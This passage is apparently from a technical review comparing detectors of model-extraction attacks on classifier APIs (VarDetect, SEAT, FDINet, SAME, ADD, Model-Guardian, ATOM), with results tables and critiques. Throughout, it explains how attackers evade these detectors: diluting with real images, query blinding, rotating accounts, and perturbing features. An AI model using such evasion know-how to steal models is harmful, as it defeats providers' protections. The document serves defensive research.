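The undefended figures for photographs come from the paper's appendix. The main results list 81.10%, 93.96% and 92.57%, but the same three numbers appear in the appendix as success rates for adversarial examples, so they are probably a copying error. The drop is very large with either set of figures. An accuracy of 12.24% on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, is hardly better than guessing.

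With perturbed images, the attacker loses only nine points on Fashion-MNIST, even though VarDetect detects this attack at higher thresholds than it detects photographs on the other two datasets. The detector works, but the attacker sends its stock of real images first. These look benign, so the attacker already has their labels by the time enough perturbed copies have entered the queue to trigger the alarm. A substitute learns far more from a few real images than from the same number of unrelated photographs.

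Other figures fit this explanation. Without a defence, the attacker with perturbed images reached 80.86% on Fashion-MNIST after 10,000 queries, and the next 90,000 added less than four points. Under the defence, all five perturbation attacks tested on Fashion-MNIST kept between 74% and 77%, while all five photograph attacks fell to between 10% and 12%. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) trained substitutes on only 100 answers to photographs from other collections. These substitutes reached about 17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about 79% for those trained on 50,000 answers.

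A detector that flags queries far from benign data can't catch the queries that help the attacker most, because those are the closest to that data. How much damage an early alarm prevents therefore depends on how many real images the attacker already has, and the true positive rate doesn't measure the damage prevented.

Blocking was also less effective against adversarial examples than against copying. On Fashion-MNIST, the substitute had only 12.24% accuracy, but its adversarial examples still fooled the original model 55.79% of the time, compared with 81.10% without the defence. For one perturbation attack on SVHN, the success rate was higher with the defence (50.02%) than without it (39.75%).

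It is unclear which threshold these results used, since the main text gives 0.25 and the appendix gives 0.5. The difference matters because 0.25 would also have blocked the honest clients with unseen classes on two of the three datasets.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the queue can mix extraction queries with real images. Pal and colleagues tested mixes with 5%, 15% and 25% extraction queries. On Fashion-MNIST, attackers at 5% stayed under the 0.25 threshold. At 15%, VarDetect caught every attack on every dataset except the attack that used public photographs on GTSR, which it caught at 25%.

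The dilution law predicts the result at 5%. Unsquared MMD falls in proportion to the attacker fraction, so at 5% even an attacker whose queries all landed on the outlier centre would add only about 0.15 to the MMD, not counting the floor of the estimate. A provider could lower the threshold to catch this attacker, but that would flag even more honest clients with unfamiliar images.

Pal and colleagues treat the added queries as a burden on the attacker, who has to send four to nearly seven queries for each useful one to stay undetected at those fractions, and 20 at 5%. But if the cover queries are real images from the problem domain, the API labels those too, and such labels are the most valuable. This reduces the burden as long as the attacker has enough real images to avoid repeating a small set.

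The researchers also tested an attacker who has full access to the encoder and alters each image step by step to make it look benign. They report that this attack never succeeded. However, the printed update rule appears to move queries away from the benign centre, so the reported robustness needs checking against the code.

### Photographs close to the training data

ImageNet photographs are very different from traffic signs, house numbers and greyscale pictures of clothing. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave VarDetect a harder task with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small colour photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes. One attacker sent CIFAR-100 images to the CIFAR-10 classifier, or the reverse. Another sent TinyImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size. Two others sent real images that they had perturbed.

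They kept VarDetect's default configuration but had to supply their own rule for the threshold, which they set to the highest score among 40,000 random batches of benign test images. They then simulated 10,000 benign users and 10,000 attackers of each kind.

| Protected classifier | Queries per decision | Perturbed images flagged | Other CIFAR set flagged | TinyImageNet flagged | Benign users flagged |
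|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 100% | 0.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 100% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 0.13% |

With VarDetect's usual 100 queries, the detector caught every attacker who perturbed images but missed nearly all who sent photographs. This is expected when the training outliers are made of noise, because the encoder has learned to recognise grain and speckle, which clean photographs lack.

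Part of the failure comes from the strict threshold. For TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.3%, so attackers usually scored higher than benign users, and a provider that accepted more false alarms would have caught many more of them. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 69.8%. The encoder hardly separates these two datasets, so no threshold would help much.

Longer windows helped a great deal, but they let each attacker collect 500 answers before the first decision. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues were comparing VarDetect with their own detector, which caught all four attacks at 100 queries, so they had little incentive to tune VarDetect for the new data. VarDetect might have done better with different bandwidths or a different mix of outliers.

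All of these experiments use images a few dozen pixels wide. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also used photographs of birds and household objects that were 224 pixels wide, but only to test their own detector. A VAE has to rebuild its images pixel by pixel, which gets harder as the images grow, and neither group tested whether VarDetect's encoder still separates attacks from benign queries at 224 pixels.

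## How does a trained similarity encoder expose an extraction account?

VarDetect measures how far an account's queries lie from the protected model's training data. SEAT (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training), which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in the same year, instead compares each new query with the account's own earlier queries and counts the near-copies. The provider cancels the account when the count passes a limit.

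The design comes from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which describes a detector for clients who use an API to search for adversarial examples. If the API returns only a label, the attacker can't calculate which small change to a picture will fool the classifier. The usual attacks find one by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. Chen and colleagues built an encoder to recognise those versions, and suggested model extraction as a problem for later work.

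### Teaching an encoder what a near-copy is

Pixel distance can be large even between near-copies, and attackers can exploit this. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes it only slightly brighter. But the picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the Euclidean distance between the brighter copy and the original is 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained an encoder *E* on two kinds of pairs. A similar pair is a training picture and a randomly altered copy of it. The eight alterations were two kinds of noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, and changes to brightness, contrast and the scale of the pixel values. A dissimilar pair is two different training pictures, even if both show a cat.

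For a similar pair (*x*, *x*⁺) and a dissimilar pair (*u*, *v*), training minimises the contrastive loss

*L* = ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*⁺)‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*E*(*u*) − *E*(*v*)‖²).

The first term pulls the embeddings of similar pairs together. The second pushes dissimilar pairs apart until the distance between them reaches a margin *m*, which Chen and colleagues set to √10, or about 3.16. A similar pair whose embeddings are 0.5 apart adds 0.25 to the loss. A dissimilar pair adds 6 if its embeddings are 2 apart and nothing if they are 4 apart. Without the margin, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing dissimilar pairs further apart, while doing little to bring similar pairs together.

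The encoder began as a small classifier with 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers and trained it further on the pairs. This training needed no attack queries, but the defender's list of alterations determines what the encoder learns to treat as a copy.

### How the 2019 detector performed

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new query in the embedding space. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The provider then cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another one with an empty history. The number of alarms is therefore roughly the number of accounts an attack uses up.

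Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that 0.1% of the training pictures would raise an alarm if a client sent them all in random order. Because this rate is per query, a client who sent all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would set off about 50 alarms, and one is enough to lose the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may need a lower rate in practice.

In tests of two standard attacks, both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. This is the fastest rate the rule allows, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The NES attack, which tries many random variations of a picture to estimate which direction to move in, took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The boundary attack, which moves a picture along the border between two classes, set off 288 alarms in 14,720 queries.

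The researchers then tested query blinding, their term for altering every query to hide the repetition. Pixel distance worked as well as the encoder against mild alterations. The table gives the results for stronger alterations, averaged over the attacks that succeeded.

| NES attacker's alteration | Queries | Alarms with the encoder | Alarms with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
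| Pixel scale | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Learned by a network | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

The encoder was trained on the first three alterations and still detected the attacker at almost every opportunity. In the last row, the attacker trained a network to change each picture as much as possible while keeping its label, which reduced the alarms to about one per 138 queries. An encoder trained only on a fixed list of alterations is evidently weaker against changes designed to defeat it.

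The results apply only to APIs that return a label without probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that a version of NES could get past the detector when the API returned probabilities.

### Why SEAT trains against the worst perturbation

Extraction attackers also send images they have deliberately altered. In the doubling attack that Juuti and colleagues re-ran, the attacker chooses pixel shifts that disturb the substitute model, and these move a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 5.5 units in pixel space. The pixel-distance version of the 2019 detector had a threshold of 5.07, so it would not count a copy moved the full 5.5 units as close to its original.

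The direction of the change can also cause problems for a learned encoder. Changes that fool one neural network often fool others trained on similar data, so a change designed to disturb the substitute may also move the encoder's embedding. Random noise of the same size is much less likely to do this, so training an encoder only with random noise leaves out the harder case.

Adversarial training provides that practice. At each training step, the defender searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the network as it currently stands, and then trains the network to withstand it. Applied to the contrastive loss, this means replacing the first term with

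max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x* + δ)‖².

The search tries to find a perturbation δ, no larger than a limit ε, that moves the embedding of *x* + δ as far as possible from that of *x*. Training then adjusts the encoder to bring the two embeddings back together, and the search repeats against the adjusted encoder. Chen and colleagues had suggested a related scheme, in which the encoder trains in competition with the network that disguises the queries.

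The limit ε must be large enough to cover the attacker's changes, because the encoder only learns to withstand perturbations up to that size. But if ε is so large that the perturbed pictures no longer resemble their originals, the encoder may start to treat different pictures from honest clients as copies.

### Counting pairs

*深度神经网络模型窃取检测方法* ("Methods for detecting the theft of deep neural network models"; 张, 2023), a master's student's seminar presentation at the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes SEAT's procedure as follows.

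1. The provider trains the encoder on the protected model's training set.
2. It stores the embedding of every query an account sends.
3. For each new query, it finds the nearest earlier embedding from that account. If the distance is below a threshold, the two queries form a pair.
4. It counts the account's pairs and cancels the account when there are too many.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, the distance threshold is 0.8, and the provider cancels an account at its third pair.

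| Query | Embedding | Nearest earlier query | Distance | Pairs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | none | – | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | (9, 6) | 2 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 5 | (5.3, 1.4) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The provider cancels the account after the sixth query. Query 6 is 1.0 away from query 1, too far to pair with it, but it is close to query 3, which is a copy of query 1. Counting by nearest neighbour can therefore detect an attacker whose queries move away from a seed picture in small steps.

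Counting similar pairs suits extraction better than the 2019 rule, which averages the distance from a query to its 50 nearest neighbours. Someone searching for an adversarial example sends thousands of versions of one picture, while an extraction attacker sends a few versions of each of many pictures. If the attacker starts with 100 seeds and doubles the collection every round, there are only 32 versions of each seed after five rounds, including the seed itself. The 50 nearest neighbours of any query would therefore include unrelated pictures, which would raise the average distance. A pair counter can start registering copies at query 101, the first query after the seeds.

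Storing the embeddings is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a client who queried Google's image API at its maximum rate for 100 hours would send 10.8 million queries. At 256 numbers each, the embeddings would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month to store.

The provider sets the thresholds with benign data. A looser distance threshold catches copies that the attacker has changed more, but it also marks more pairs of honest queries as similar, so the provider has to raise the limit on the number of pairs. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows SEAT in choosing a threshold that gives few false alarms on a validation set.

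A fixed limit on the pair count could eventually lead the provider to cancel every busy account, even if the limit looks generous in a short test. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of queries. If any two of an honest client's queries have a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough to pair, the client will have about half a pair on average after 1,000 queries, but about 50 after 10,000. 张 raises the same objection, since the count can only go up. The provider could let the limit rise with the length of the history, or count pairs only among recent queries.

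### The price of 30 accounts

In SEAT's experiments, the attacker could continue from a new account after each cancellation, and the measure was how many accounts the whole extraction took. According to Zhang, attackers who perturbed seed pictures lost at least 29 accounts, whichever dataset the seeds came from. Unlike the blocked attackers in the VarDetect experiments, they kept the answers from each cancelled account and completed the extraction with about 30 accounts.

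The effect on the attacker's budget depends on the price of an account. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Chen and colleagues quote for Google's image API in 2019, a 10,000-query attack costs $15. If accounts cost $1 each, needing 30 accounts instead of one raises the total from $16 to $45. At $10 each, it raises the total from $25 to $315. A provider that makes accounts more expensive by requiring a verified phone number or credit card therefore gets more protection from the same detector.

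The SEAT paper also tests attackers who know about the defence. Some trained their own similarity encoder and withheld any query that looked too close to an earlier one, while others used query blinding. Zhang reports that PRADA cancelled the most accounts under ordinary attacks, but SEAT did best against these informed attackers. Zhang credits SEAT's encoder and its randomness for this result. An attacker's encoder won't agree exactly with the provider's, so the provider's encoder will still match some queries that pass the attacker's check as similar pairs.

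Learning the provider's encoder from its decisions would be slow. For the 2019 detector, Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each cancelled account by noting which query triggered the cancellation.

Large attackers can lose many accounts and keep operating. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) lists SEAT among the defences that judge one account at a time, and cites Anthropic's report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Losing 29 accounts would hardly affect an operation of that size.

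A provider could search for near-copies across accounts instead. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) describes a similar check for image models that return embeddings instead of labels. The check searches past queries for other versions of the same image. If the attacker sends these versions from different accounts, the provider has to compare queries from many accounts and find which ones keep sending matching images.

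### Attackers who don't repeat themselves

In 张's description of the SEAT results, every attack starts from seed images. The presentation lists public photographs as a way to evade the detector, because they contain few of the similar pairs it counts.

Yao and colleagues tested this case while comparing SEAT with their own detector. They used their own implementation of SEAT and started its encoder from the protected classifier. The table shows the percentage of 500-query batches that SEAT flagged.

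| Client sends | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed seeds (JBA) | 91% | 74% | 89% | 69% |
| Perturbed seeds (T-RND) | 90% | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| Natural pictures (Knockoff) | 55% | 65% | 0% | 62% |
| Natural pictures (ActiveThief) | 45% | 55% | 0% | 63% |
| Generated pictures (DFME) | 75% | 89% | 79% | 81% |
| Generated pictures (DaST) | 77% | 85% | 90% | 87% |
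| Benign pictures | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% |

SEAT caught natural pictures less often than perturbed seeds on every dataset, and it caught none of the natural face pictures. On the other three datasets, it still flagged roughly half or more of the natural-picture batches, which is surprising if those batches contain no repetition. The attackers' photograph collections may include near-duplicates. The encoder may also place different pictures of the same class close together, as the classifier it came from had learned to do.

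Substitutes trained on natural pictures also copied the model better than those trained on perturbed seeds. On CIFAR-10, the right class was among their top three predictions 95% to 97% of the time, against 55% to 63% for perturbed seeds. Part of that gap comes from an overlap between the attackers' photographs and CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, all four substitutes were poor, with top-three accuracy of 34% for natural pictures and 22% to 27% for perturbed seeds.

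With batches of 50 queries, SEAT caught at most 11.4% of the seed-based attacks. On traffic signs it flagged about 4%, the same as its false-alarm rate. A batch of 500 contains about 100 times as many pairs as a batch of 50, which helps explain the difference in results between the two batch sizes. SEAT is meant to search an account's whole history, so testing it on separate batches may understate how well it detects a long attack.

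The false-alarm rates are uncertain too. The results for 500 queries are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 batches of each kind. Zero alarms in 100 benign batches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far above the 0.05% in SEAT's original results.

The other weakness is that legitimate customers also send similar pictures. 张 gives two examples, a customer who accidentally sends the same pictures twice and photographs of twins. An encoder that ignores small changes in position and brightness will match such pictures, and the bursts from Juuti and colleagues' simulated car, more reliably than pixel distance does. Text has the same problem. When Liu and colleagues adapted SEAT to text, it flagged every window that contained only extraction queries, but also 13.6% of the benign windows.

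## Can the protected model's own features, or a reconstruction error, replace a separate encoder?

SEAT and VarDetect both require the provider to train a second network for comparing queries. But an image classifier already produces a list of numbers for each picture at every layer. FDINet, the detector from Yao and colleagues, measures distances between those lists. Another approach measures how accurately a network trained on benign images can rebuild a query.

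Like the per-query version of VarDefend, both approaches can score a query without a record of earlier ones. In later experiments on small images, scoring queries one at a time caused many more false alarms than scoring them in batches.

### Distances inside the protected model

FDINet starts from anchors, which are training images that the protected model classifies with high confidence. The provider picks *K* anchors for each class. When a query *x* arrives, the model predicts a class *c*, and the provider compares *x* with the anchors of that class. For layer *l* and anchor *a*<sub>c,j</sub>, the feature distortion index is

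*I* = ‖*F*<sup>l</sup>(*x*) − *F*<sup>l</sup>(*a*<sub>c,j</sub>)‖,

where *F*<sup>l</sup> is the output of layer *l*. For CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues used 100 anchors per class and five layers, so each query became a vector of 500 distances. For their three other classifiers they used 20 anchors per class, which gave 100 distances.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier labels a photograph of a dog "yield". The photograph may be fairly close to the yield-sign anchors in the last layer, which determines the label, but far from them in earlier layers, which respond more to edges and textures. Keeping all the distances separate preserves this difference between layers.

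A small neural network then classifies the vector as benign or attack. Its benign training examples are the protected model's own training images, and its attack examples are outliers from another image collection. The provider computes the share of a client's latest 50 or 500 queries that the network classifies as attacks, and flags the client if this share is more than three standard deviations above the mean share for benign validation data.

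The table shows the percentage of 50-query batches that FDINet flagged.

| Client sends | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed seeds (JBA) | 89.9% | 90.3% | 96.6% | 92.8% |
| Perturbed seeds (T-RND) | 93.1% | 90.4% | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Natural pictures (Knockoff) | 80.3% | 100% | 83.9% | 88.7% |
| Natural pictures (ActiveThief) | 82.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
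| Generated pictures (DFME) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Generated pictures (DaST) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Benign pictures | 1.7–4.1% | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0% |

With 500 queries, FDINet caught every batch from DFME and DaST, the two data-free attacks, on all four classifiers. It caught 80% to 100% of the batches from the other attacks. The paper also claims that 50 queries are enough to raise an alarm on traffic signs "with an average confidence of 96.08%". This figure is the average share of attack queries that the network classified as attacks, not the probability that an alarm is correct.

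Longer batches hardly improved detection of perturbed seed images. On traffic signs, detection fell slightly, from about 90% to 87% or 88%. If each query had the same independent chance of looking suspicious, longer batches should have brought detection close to 100%. The misses are probably clustered in stretches of the attack that look benign, such as the seed images themselves.

The choice of outliers also makes the results for natural pictures look better than they might be in practice. For CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions, the defender's outliers and the attackers' pictures came from separate parts of the same collection, but a real provider wouldn't know which collection an attacker would use. The face experiment is a fairer test because the defender used VGGFace2 and the attackers used LFW. FDINet still caught most of the attackers' batches in that experiment.

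An attacker who knows the detector's design can evade it much better. Yao and colleagues gave such an attacker a few of the protected model's training images and a public image encoder. The attacker altered each query to bring its features closer to those of a training image. On CIFAR-10, this cut detection of the Knockoff attack from 80% to 32% with one encoder and to 51% with another. Perturbed seeds and generated pictures remained about as easy to detect as before.

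Attackers could also escape detection by mixing in benign queries. With batches of 50, they needed 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total, meaning that 40% to 17% of their queries were part of the attack.

### Linking accounts by their distance vectors

Queries from the same attack tend to have similar distance vectors, and Yao and colleagues use this to find colluding accounts. They discard the clients that FDINet classifies as benign, then apply a t-test to each pair of remaining clients to check whether their average vectors differ by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is above 0.05, they conclude that the two clients are colluding.

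The paper simulates 100 clients, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and reports over 91% accuracy for every attack. But its accuracy formula counts only pairs of colluding clients, so a rule that always answered "colluding" would score 100%. If the calculation included all pairs among the 100 clients, a rule that always answered "not colluding" would score at least 96%, because even 20 colluders form only 190 of the 4,950 pairs. The provider needs separate error rates for colluding pairs that the detector misses and other pairs that it wrongly flags.

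The test also treats finding no difference between two clients as evidence of collusion. With only a few queries per account, a t-test would rarely find a difference between any two clients. Each client in the simulation sent 50,000 queries, enough for a whole extraction attack, whereas the accounts in the campaign OpenAI observed sent about four each.

The vectors also depend more on the pictures than on who sent them. FDINet had trouble distinguishing Knockoff from ActiveThief because both attacks used the same photographs. Two unrelated attackers who downloaded the same public dataset could therefore be mistaken for colluders.

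### Rebuilding the query

*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns only what the protected model's training images look like. It argues against detectors that learn to classify queries as benign or malicious, because they need auxiliary outliers and may be confidently wrong about attack queries that don't resemble those outliers.

SAME's first component is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a whole image from its visible parts. Xie and colleagues train it on the protected model's training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

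Reconstruction error doesn't work well for perturbed seeds, because a slightly altered training image is still easy to rebuild. SAME therefore adds an auxiliary model with the same architecture as the protected one. It is trained on rebuilt images to reproduce the protected model's predictions on the originals. If rebuilding an image removes a perturbation that had changed the protected model's prediction, the two models' predictions will differ.

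For a query *x* and its rebuilt version *x̂*, the anomaly score is

*S*(*x*) = α ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − α) ‖*F*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>aux</sub>(*x̂*)‖²,

where *F*<sub>V</sub> is the protected model, *F*<sub>aux</sub> is the auxiliary model, and α sets the weight of the two terms. A photograph of an unfamiliar object should raise the first term, and a perturbed training image should raise the second.

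SAME needs the training images and the protected model's predictions, but not the model's internal features. Xie and colleagues compared it with two detectors that use auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure trains the protected model to give every class the same probability for outliers. The ensemble method trains several models to disagree on outliers. The table gives the AUROC for single queries, with 1,000 attack queries for MNIST and 6,000 for CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of benign queries that SAME flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attack queries.

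| Protected classifier | Attacker sends | Outlier exposure | Ensemble | SAME | Benign queries flagged by SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Perturbed seeds | 58.7% | 66.1% | 93.3% | 27.4% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten digits | 91.8% | 86.0% | 99.4% | 1.3% |
| MNIST | Generated pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perturbed seeds | 74.5% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 77.4% | 71.7% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
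| CIFAR-10 | Generated pictures | 74.0% | 80.4% | 97.6% | 12.5% |

The paper's text gives higher figures for SAME in the last two rows (92.53% and 100%). The table's lower figures are more credible because they are close to the results for 10,000 queries (83.8% and 98.2%).

SAME performed at least as well as both alternatives in every row. It also left the protected model unchanged, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 83.3%, compared with 80.8% under outlier exposure and 80.4% with the ensemble. But to catch 95% of perturbed seeds or photographs on CIFAR-10, a provider would have to flag about half of all benign queries.

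SAME separates two sets of handwritten digits almost perfectly, even though both contain the same ten digits, so its scores must depend on handwriting style or image processing. An honest client with a different scanner might also get high scores. Xie and colleagues took their benign queries from the same datasets as the training images, so their experiments didn't test this.

Xie and colleagues also tested each of the score's two terms separately. On MNIST, reconstruction error did about as well as the full score. On CIFAR-10, the two terms performed about equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Training the autoencoder for longer widened the gap in reconstruction error between benign images and both photographs and generated pictures. With perturbed seeds, however, longer training improved reconstruction of the attack images as well as the benign ones, which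 is why the auxiliary model is needed. A larger encoder output also improved detection.

*Making models more secure* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes GuardNet, which uses reconstruction error to adjust its decision threshold to try to reduce false alarms for honest clients whose queries differ from the training data. GuardNet looks for malicious pairs of queries using "boundary features", which presumably describe how close a query is to the border between two classes, and the distance between the two queries. To measure reconstruction error, it rebuilds the queries with a VAE and computes the Wasserstein distance between the originals and the rebuilt versions, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set.

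The abstract reports fewer attack queries and markedly fewer false positives, but gives no figures. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs also produces a large Wasserstein distance, so an adjustment that makes the rule more lenient at large distances could help that attacker.

### One query or many

SAME scores each query alone, FDINet scores queries alone but decides on a batch, and GuardNet looks for pairs. An attacker therefore can't lower a query's SAME score by adding cover traffic. When Xie and colleagues varied the proportion of attack queries from 1% to 90%, SAME's AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 87% and 89%. Spreading queries over many accounts doesn't change the scores either, but GuardNet can't find a pair if the attacker sends its two queries from accounts that the provider doesn't compare.

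The false alarm rate is high. In the CIFAR-10 test where 1% of queries were attacks, catching 95% of the attack queries would also flag 61% of benign queries, so only about 1.5% of flagged queries would be attacks.

Counting flags over several queries can make this weak evidence strong. At SAME's flag rates for CIFAR-100 photographs, an honest client would get about 22 flags in 50 queries, and an attacker about 47 or 48. A limit of 40 flags would almost always separate them if the queries were independent. FDINet already benefits from combining queries. On traffic signs, its network classified up to 44% of individual benign queries as attacks, but none of the benign batches in the table set off an alarm.

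The independence assumption fails for an honest client whose pictures are all unusual in the same way. For example, if the client's camera makes every picture look suspicious, counting more pictures makes a false alarm more likely.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, compared single queries with windows directly. Their detector, ADD, uses the protected model's own features and needs no outliers or extra training. For each class, the provider stores the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training images' features. The covariance matrix describes how the features spread around the mean. The provider then takes an account's latest *N* queries, groups them by predicted class, and computes

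*d*<sub>c</sub> = ‖μ<sub>train</sub> − μ<sub>account</sub>‖² + tr[Σ<sub>train</sub> + Σ<sub>account</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>train</sub>Σ<sub>account</sub>)<sup>½</sup>],

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The final score averages *d*<sub>c</sub> over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each.

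The table compares ADD's AUROC with that of two standard scores for single queries. One is the classifier's confidence in its top answer, and the other is an "energy" score computed from the classifier's outputs for all classes.

| Protected classifier | Attacker sends | Confidence | Energy | ADD | Queries per ADD window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 59.9% | 71.0% | 100% | 8 |
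| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 89.1% | 90.5% | 100% | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 76.8% | 77.2% | 97.9% | 256 |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 84.4% | 87.6% | 99.97% | 32 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence that the protected model's features can replace a separate encoder. ADD completely separated honest clients from attackers with eight queries. On the same two datasets, VarDetect's AUROC was only 69.8% with 100 queries, although the classifiers and other details differed. A classifier's features have to capture differences between objects, not just between clean and noisy pictures.

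The right window size varied greatly between datasets, and a provider without attack traffic wouldn't know which to choose. Even a window of eight queries is too long if an attacker sends only four from each account. The query histories again take little storage. Mei and colleagues calculate that one gigabyte holds 64-query histories for 16,384 accounts.

ADD also handled some unfamiliar queries from honest clients. When these clients sent the CIFAR-10 classifier photographs from another collection, STL-10, a window of 16 queries gave a false positive rate of 1.1% at 95% detection. Judging single queries by confidence gave 58%. For MNIST, ADD's false positive rate was 8.0% when honest clients sent digits from another source, and 14.5% when they sent only three of the ten digits. The attack data in both tests favoured ADD. For example, the attackers sent pictures of clothing to the MNIST classifier.

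How much a detection error harms an honest client also depends on how the provider responds. Xie and colleagues suggest pairing SAME with a computational puzzle that gets harder as the query's score rises, which disrupts an honest client less than a refusal. Mei and colleagues give suspicious accounts random labels, which reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 substitute from 87.1% to 10.3% with no loss of accuracy for honest clients sending test images.

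They also tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images into a total of 50,000 queries. The resulting substitute had only 25.9% accuracy, but labels for the real images alone would have given the attacker 70.8%. Like VarDetect, the detector offers little protection against an attacker who already has suitable data.

### Recognising generated pictures

A provider can also look for signs that a computer generated the query. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against data-free attacks. It passes each picture through a fixed image network and computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's output. The resulting map of gradients should show traces of the generation process more clearly than the picture itself.

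Three classifiers then take the map as input. Each is trained to distinguish real pictures from the output of a different generator, and the detector flags a query if any of the three classifies it as generated. Over seven data-free attacks, this detected 94.9% of individual attack queries on average and falsely flagged 4.1% of benign ones. When trained on the pictures instead of the maps, the same classifiers detected only 72.5% of attack queries and falsely flagged 8.0% of benign ones.

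Batches improved the results here too. With 50 queries per batch, the detection rate was between 97.3% and 99.6%, and the false alarm rate was at most 0.6%. Yang and colleagues' defense ends a client's service only after 50,000 queries, and only if more than half look malicious. Until then, it still answers the client but alters the probabilities for suspicious queries.

They also retested FDINet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50, and it caught between 86% and 94% of batches from the seven attacks. On images from other generators, it caught an average of 91% for generative adversarial networks and 81% for diffusion models, which many current image generators use. If FDINet's training outliers were photographs, as in its original experiments, these results weaken the case against learned classifiers, because the network recognised attacks that looked quite different from those outliers.

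Model-Guardian can't replace FDINet in general, because it detects traces of an image generator, and an attacker's queries have none if they are real photographs. Honest clients may also send AI-generated pictures, which the detector would have no basis for distinguishing from attack queries.

### Detectors for graph models

Graph neural networks make predictions about items in a network, such as the topic of a paper in a citation graph. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2025) studies a service where clients choose an item from a fixed graph and receive its predicted class. The provider trained its model on the same graph, so no item is out of distribution. An attacker might still be detectable from the order in which it requests items.

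ATOM represents each query by averaging the protected model's embeddings of the queried item and its neighbours, then scaling the average by the item's k-core value. This value is the largest *k* for which the item belongs to a group where every member has at least *k* neighbours within the group. A recurrent network, which carries information from one query to the next, processes the embeddings and the changes between successive ones. A decision component trained with reinforcement learning then classifies the client.

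ATOM needs examples of attacks for training, and Cheng and colleagues generate them with three algorithms that choose informative items. They measure performance by recall (the true positive rate) and by the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged clients who are attackers.

| Graph | VarDetect F1 | ATOM F1 | ATOM recall | ATOM precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
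| Wisconsin | 64.3% | 81.5% | 90.9% | 74% |
| Cornell | 68.2% | 89.7% | 96.2% | 84% |
| Cora | 62.0% | 86.9% | 93.7% | 81% |
| Citeseer | 53.2% | 78.9% | 85.7% | 73% |
| PubMed | 55.2% | 83.2% | 92.4% | 76% |

The adaptation of VarDetect did much worse, as expected of a detector designed for out-of-distribution images. Scaling by k-core value was especially important to ATOM. Without it, ATOM's F1 score fell from 86.9% to 67.9% on Cora and from 83.2% to 54.8% on PubMed.

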